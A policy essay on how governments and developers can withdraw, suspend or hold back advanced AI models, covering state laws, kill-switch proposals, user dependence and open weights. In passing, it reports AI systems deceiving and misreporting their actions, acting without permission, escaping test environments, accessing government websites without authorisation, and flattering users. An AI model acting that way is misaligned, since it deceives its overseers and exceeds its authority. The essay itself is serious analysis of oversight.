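State laws do more to inform officials about dangerous models than to let them act. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the threat is imminent, they must tell law enforcement within 24 hours, according to the California Legislature's committee analysis. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties from developers that don't comply. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public may not learn of a reported incident.

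Most jailbreaks would probably never reach that office. The statute defines a critical safety incident mainly as actual harm, such as deaths or injuries after someone steals the weights or a developer loses control of a model. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Even a universal jailbreak fits none of these categories if nobody has yet used it to hurt anyone. The reporting deadline would also have been a problem in June. If the Amazon finding had counted as an incident and the reporting period had started on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive raised it with officials, Anthropic's report would have been due on 26 June, two weeks after the shutdown.

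SB 53 also lets the state fine a large developer that doesn't follow the safety framework it publishes under the law, including any rule in it for withdrawing a model. The risk of a fine makes a withdrawal rule more valuable to the public, but also gives developers a reason to leave it out.

New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Faster reports would help officials, but the reporting requirement does not itself let them order a developer to withdraw a model.

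### Proposed shutdown powers

Two proposals would create that power. The first is the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced in July 2026. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Tom's Hardware reports that it would cover companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train.

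A company that defies an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, or about $7.3 billion a year. The maximum daily fine is roughly 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company covered. A developer earning more than $7.3 billion a year from one model could in theory pay the fine and still have revenue left, although few companies would openly defy a government order for long.

The bill was a reaction to models acting outside their instructions, so it fits jailbreaks poorly. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists as triggers a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The Amazon finding involved neither. Even a jailbreak that led to a catastrophe might not clearly qualify, because the model would have done what its user asked. The government would also have to wait for the harm, whereas the purpose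 of withdrawing a model over a jailbreak is to act before someone uses the jailbreak.

California's proposal comes closer to covering jailbreaks. In November 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency, advised by four outside experts, recommended letting officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) links the proposal to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments. But officials could also act on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, which could include someone using a universal jailbreak to build a weapon.

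UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a proposal under which an emergency order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. For example, they could not shut down a whole model if sending all biology questions to a weaker one were enough to contain a biology jailbreak. They would have to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed, and the Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had gone wrong.

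CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would use the power only when a company refuses to contain the problem itself. The same recommendations would shorten SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours and make developers show that they can shut a model down. They would also let the state license the independent auditors who test models, and perhaps assign them to companies, so that auditors depend less on those companies' goodwill. None of this is law yet. The legislature was due to return on 7 December, when members could begin introducing bills.

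### The United Kingdom and China

The United Kingdom has no statute on advanced AI models. Its AI Security Institute tests them with the developers' cooperation, but it cannot order a company to withdraw one.

China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, let regulators order a provider to suspend its service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. A provider that finds its model producing illegal content must stop the output, correct the model by retraining or other means, and report the problem. The rules mainly cover content and personal data, but they would seem to apply to a jailbreak that produced illegal weapons instructions.

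### Proof, interim suspension and return

Three of these powers or proposals are detailed enough to compare. The export control row describes how Commerce used its power in June.

| | EU, Article 93 | US export control letter | California's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | European Commission | Commerce Department | State officials |
| Finding required | Withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control |
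| Suspension before a hearing | Only in urgent cases | Yes | Yes |
| Challenge | EU courts | Limited court review | Court review, with a possible temporary injunction |
| Condition for return | None stated; commitments can be binding | A licence, or Commerce lifts the control | The imminent danger has passed |
| Status | In force since 2 August 2026 | Used in June 2026 | Needs legislation |

The findings a government must make before acting matter most for a jailbreak. The Amazon finding would almost certainly not have met California's test, because even officials who thought it serious did not publicly claim that a catastrophe was imminent. Under the export rules, Commerce needed to find only a risk that the wrong foreigners would use the model, and that risk exists for almost any capable model that anyone can sign up for.

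### Statutory process or executive discretion

Speed is the best argument for letting officials act at their own discretion. Anthropic's users lost access less than five hours after the letter arrived, whereas a new regulation would have taken months. Discretion also lets officials act on intelligence they can't publish, or on a jailbreak whose details would help attackers. A statute written today may describe the wrong danger in two years, as the Kill Switch Act arguably already does for jailbreaks.

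Critics of the June order object mainly to its lack of any standard. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, told Politico that the approach was "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. Just Security argues that private, one-off directives leave the industry and the public uninformed about the threat. Without published criteria, other developers can't tell what would get their own models recalled. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) presents the order as further evidence that companies need a more stable system.

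Discretion also makes it hard to rule out a political motive. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that, in the government's wider conflict with Anthropic, one court permanently blocked a designation against the company on constitutional and procedural grounds, while an appeals court upheld another. Those cases did not concern the export order, but they show that an order based on disputed authority can fail in court. That would be a serious weakness in a real emergency if a less cooperative company challenged the order.

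Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic added that the rules should apply equally to all leading developers. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous models, and for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, only days before the letter arrived. Anthropic has an obvious interest in rules that would have spared it in June, but its request suggests that it does not oppose all government control.

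A statute can partly reconcile speed with fair procedure by allowing officials to suspend a model first and justify the decision afterwards, as California's proposal does. Deciding how much evidence to require for the first few days of a suspension is harder.

The invented figures from the earlier comparison of repair and withdrawal give a rough idea. There, withdrawal cost $1 million a day and prevented $45 million in expected daily harm from a universal bypass, but only $40,000 from a narrow one. If *q* is the probability that a newly reported bypass is universal, a day's suspension is worthwhile when

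45q + 0.04(1 − q) > 1

This holds when *q* is above about 2%. On these numbers, officials should suspend a model for a day even if the bypass will most likely turn out to be narrow. But when *q* is exactly 2%, 98 of every 100 suspensions would be over a narrow bypass. Officials who wanted to punish a company could also justify a 2% suspicion about almost any model.

A low standard of evidence for an initial suspension is safe only if the suspension expires quickly. A statute could let officials suspend a model on reasonable suspicion for perhaps 72 hours, and require them to give the developer their evidence in writing by the end of that time. To extend the suspension, they would have to persuade a court that the bypass was serious and that no narrower measure would work. California's "compelling evidence" standard is much stricter at the start. It would protect developers from weak accusations,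 but it could leave a dangerous model online while officials investigate the extent of a bypass.

A mandatory shutdown mechanism may also create risks, and the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* opposes such mechanisms for that reason. An attacker who gained control of one could cut off hospitals or security teams that depend on the model. That is a good reason to protect the mechanism and limit who can use it, but a weaker reason not to have one, because developers that host their own models can already switch them off.

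## What makes withdrawal difficult in practice

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Deciding to do so is harder once people depend on the model and the developer earns money from it. Withdrawal may also achieve little if attackers can switch to another model, and it is impossible once outsiders have copies of the weights.

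### Rolling back an update

OpenAI had an easy case in April 2025, when it undid an update that had made its model GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, but nobody had jailbroken it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company finished deploying the update on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

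The circumstances favoured withdrawal because the previous version was ready and behaved better. The bad update had also been fully deployed for only three days, so few people could have come to rely on it.

Going back to the previous version after a jailbreak may not be any safer. If both versions use the same classifier, a request that gets past it on one will probably get past it on the other. Going back to a less capable model reduces the danger, since an attacker can do less with it, but customers lose the abilities they were paying for.

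### Users who depend on a model

OpenAI met far more resistance in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the older model for most users. The company presented the change as an upgrade, and it wasn't a response to a jailbreak either. Users began protesting within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. VentureBeat reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

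In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used a protest hashtag. About 13% described dependence on the model for work, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One user with a creative business called losing the model without notice a huge blow. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, all of which had joined the protest, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how common such dependence or attachment was among ChatGPT's users.

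Lai argues that taking away users' choice turned private complaints into a protest about rights. The study can show that the two kinds of complaint occurred together, but not that one caused the other. A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), classified roughly 57,000 posts, about 10% of them under user rights and AI governance. Users also discussed the notice period, the pace of retirement and whether the replacement was ready.

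Naito (2025) argues in *The GPT-4o Shock* that once many users are attached to a model, changing or removing it becomes politically and commercially difficult, even for a good reason, so developers and regulators have less time to act than they may think. The evidence is thin. Naito studied 150 posts from the first 48 hours, found by searching for reactions to GPT-4o's removal. Attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones, but these figures don't measure how attachment affects a company's decisions. OpenAI quickly reversed the removal, which is at least consistent with the argument.

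Naito recommends rolling out new models gradually and briefly keeping the old and new models available together, which is sensible for an ordinary upgrade. After a serious jailbreak, though, this overlap would leave the vulnerable model available to attackers. With advance notice, they would also know how long they had left to use it.

OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced this 15 days ahead, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that it had made newer models warmer and better at creative work. It had restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, so the share among people who could choose it was presumably higher. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes renewed protests shortly before the date, but this time the company went ahead. Even this was not a full withdrawal, because according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o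 and other ChatGPT models*, the model remained available through the API, which businesses use to build their own products. It also came six months after the first attempt, which is longer than a developer with an unrepaired universal jailbreak can wait.

Businesses can be harder to move than individual users. An application that sends a model very long documents will fail if the replacement can only read shorter ones. A developer can require its customers to maintain a backup, but O'Brien and colleagues warn that some won't, or that the backup will be inadequate. They also expect dependence to worsen as more people adopt a model and use it for more sensitive work. Microsoft withdrew Tay and Meta withdrew Galactica so soon after release that little depended on them.

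The same is true of Fable 5, which had been available for three days. The June shutdown is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a developer withdrew a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year.

The invented figures from the earlier comparison of repair and withdrawal illustrate how dependence affects the decision. Withdrawal cost $1 million a day in that example, and for a universal bypass it was worthwhile if at least one misuse in 450,000 led to serious harm. If dependence raises the cost to $10 million a day, that threshold rises tenfold, to one misuse in 45,000, even though the model is no more or less dangerous than before.

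### What the developer stands to lose

O'Brien and colleagues list four reasons a developer may hesitate to withdraw a model. It could lose revenue, its reputation could suffer when customers' products break, it could face legal claims if its contracts don't allow a withdrawal, and its competitors could carry on regardless.

There is some evidence that revenue makes withdrawal harder. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, links the model's return in August to customers leaving. OpenAI says that some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred the older model's style. Both explanations can be true, since a company has good reason to listen to complaints from people who can cancel. Without a figure for the cancellations, it is hard to say how much they contributed.

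A developer may also have reason to withdraw a model to protect its reputation and limit its liability. Mother Jones reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, claiming that the company had knowingly released unsafe products, and later asked a court to stop the company from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party. Such a case would be easier to bring against a developer that knew about a serious jailbreak and kept the model online.

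O'Brien and colleagues suggest a mutual fund, like the ones shipowners use to insure each other, whose members would share the financial losses of a company that had to withdraw a model. The fund would need rules against free riders, since a company with weak safeguards would be more likely to need the money.

The concern about competitors is the hardest to test because a test requires a case in which one company stops and the others don't. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to hold back a new model is a relevant but imperfect test.

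### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September, one day before its developer conference, it became public that the company had dropped the plan. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

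The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, as with GPT-4o, was the model's behaviour and not a jailbreak. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that OpenAI had made the model less "lazy", or less likely to slack off when a task became difficult. The company then had to weigh this persistence against the risk that the model would act without authorisation.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost its competitive position because of the delay. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later and claimed that it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on one test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic also paused its release of new advanced models in November, so OpenAI was not the only company holding back. The commercial pressure was still considerable,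 since OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was days away from its stock market debut.

Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was also easier than withdrawing it after release would have been, because no customers depended on it and GPT-6 Astra was already on the market. The timing probably helped too, because OpenAI was apologising to Australia that week after its models had accessed government websites without authorisation. It would have struggled to defend releasing a model known to act without permission, so withholding the model may have been in its commercial interest.

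The evidence for withholding a model before launch can be weaker than the evidence for withdrawing it afterward. Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, some of its expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. The company released it anyway because its formal tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. A few days later, after feedback from ordinary use, it reversed the decision. Decisive evidence of a jailbreak can likewise arrive only after launch.

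OpenAI also seems to have treated GPT-6 Astra, which it had released, differently from GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had not. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains. This resembles the concern about GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI apparently left GPT-6 Astra on the market. The comparison is imperfect because the attacks were simulated and OpenAI's own tests found GPT-6.1 Astra worse. Still, I expect most companies would demand more evidence before withdrawing a product than before postponing one.

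### When attackers can go elsewhere

Withdrawal does little good if attackers can get the same help from another model, as was apparently true of the technique Amazon reported. But it can still be worthwhile when most attackers have an alternative. In the earlier example, the universal bypass would cause $50 million in expected harm a day if no attacker had an alternative, and withdrawal would cost $1 million. Withdrawal therefore remains worthwhile until 98% of attackers have an equally good alternative. A developer can't show that this many do just by pointing out that other models can do some of the same things.

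Open models may also catch up. O'Brien and colleagues note that companies may worry about this because it makes restricting a closed model less effective in the long run. General estimates of how many months open models lag behind closed ones are only a rough guide, because the lag differs between abilities and the developer needs to know it for the ability the jailbreak exposes. There was apparently no lag for the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but that doesn't mean Kimi K2.7, the open model in Anthropic's comparison, could match everything Mythos 5 can do.

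If that lag is six months, withdrawal gives defenders at most six months. This can be valuable if they use the time to repair, for instance, the software that the model could attack. It is less valuable when there is nothing comparable to repair, as may be true of some biological threats.

Substitution also makes it harder for companies to act alone. Suppose two companies' models each suffer 50 successful misuses a day, and 90% of the attackers shut out of one model would move to the other. A company that withdraws its model alone prevents five misuses a day. If both companies withdraw, and only 10% of the attackers have a third option, they prevent 90 a day. Each company can still truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would achieve little.

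A government could solve this by ordering both companies to act, although the US order in June covered only Anthropic. Companies could also coordinate voluntarily. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical leak in which the affected company informs the authorities and its competitors, and they meet to discuss whether to withdraw other models too.

### Weights outside the developer's control

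A developer cannot withdraw a model from outsiders who already have its weights. Anyone who downloads the weights has a complete working copy, which they can duplicate and run offline. Deleting the developer's own files does not affect these copies. Theft has the same result, except that the developer may not know who has a copy or whether the thief has passed it on. Even if the police recovered a stolen copy, nobody could be sure that no others existed.

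Sites that host model files can remove them, which makes a model harder to find for people who haven't downloaded it. This works best in the first hours after publication, before many copies exist. A licence can prohibit dangerous uses or require users to install updates. The developer can sue a business that ignores these terms, but they are unlikely to deter someone planning a weapons attack.

Cloud companies have more practical power. O'Brien and colleagues point out that most large AI deployments run on computers owned by a few of these companies. They could help identify who is running a dangerous model and shut it down, even if the developer has lost control of it. The proposals include a direct line between cloud companies and law enforcement, and identity checks for new customers who rent more than 1,000 chips for three months.

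Such checks would be more useful against attackers who need a lot of computing power, which may include a group running thousands of automated cyberattacks at once. Someone who wants 100 answers about a weapon needs far less, probably too little to trigger a check. Providers may also struggle to verify which model a customer is running without inspecting the customer's data, which many legitimate businesses would refuse to allow.

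A model with published weights could hardly have met the standard in version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy, because Anthropic cannot monitor use or fix jailbreaks on other people's computers. Anthropic's testers would also have had to assume that attackers could both retrain the model and write clever prompts.

One possible answer is to build safeguards that survive retraining, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. If this worked, the developer could justify release by arguing that the model lacks a dangerous ability, rather than that safeguards contain it. An attacker who had the missing material could still try to teach it to the model, so the developer would need to go beyond removing the refusal training and test how much data, skill and money that teaching would take.

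### How much evidence an irreversible release needs

A developer that can withdraw a model can afford to be wrong for a while. Let *x* be the chance that the safeguards fail, *b* the daily benefit of the model, *h* the daily harm if the safeguards have failed, and *D* the number of days before the developer withdraws it. If the model would otherwise be in use for a year, releasing it is worthwhile when

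(1 − x) · 365 · b > x · D · (h − b)

The left side is the expected benefit if the safeguards hold, and the right side is the expected net loss before withdrawal if they don't. The table uses the earlier invented figures of $1 million a day in benefit and $45 million a day in harm. Its last column covers a 60-day test that would show for certain whether the safeguards will fail, but would leave only 305 days of use.

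| Days until withdrawal | Release is worthwhile if the chance of failure is below | The test is worth the delay if the chance of failure is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 12% |
| 30 | 22% | 4% |
| 100 | 8% | 1.3% |
| Never | 2% | 0.4% |

On these numbers, a developer that can't withdraw its model needs to be about 98% confident in the safeguards before releasing it, while one that would withdraw it within ten days needs to be only slightly more than 50% confident. The second developer should still run the test first if it can, unless the chance of failure is below 12%.

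The exact percentages mean little, and the top rows are too generous if a catastrophe could happen in the first few days. The table also applies to models that run on the developer's own computers. A company might be able to switch a model off in an evening but still take 100 days to do it, because customers depend on the model and managers hope the next repair will work. Such a company should require much stronger evidence before release than its technical control over the model would suggest.

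The usual reply is that delay also does harm, because security teams that wait for a better model leave vulnerabilities unrepaired and researchers lose time. The table accounts for these harms, which is why a very small chance of failure doesn't justify a 60-day test even when the release is permanent. But the table also assumes that the test gives a clear answer, which is less realistic. Anthropic's long laboratory trial on biological risk produced ambiguous results, and a developer that waits for certainty could wait indefinitely while less careful competitors release their models.

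Open weights also benefit users because nobody can recall them. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, the people who protested in August 2025 could have kept using the model, and businesses could have built on it without worrying that OpenAI would withdraw it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that there are good reasons to give outsiders more than superficial access to advanced models, and recommend looking for ways to do so that leave the developer in control.

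I still find the argument for stronger evidence persuasive, at least for models with dangerous abilities. During a delay, people usually miss only the new model's improvements over the one they already have, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer can end a delay at any time, but it can't take back published weights. As a compromise, it could offer a model through its own service for several months before publishing the weights. It could then learn from real use while it was still able to withdraw the model, although it would learn little about what attackers could do by retraining it.
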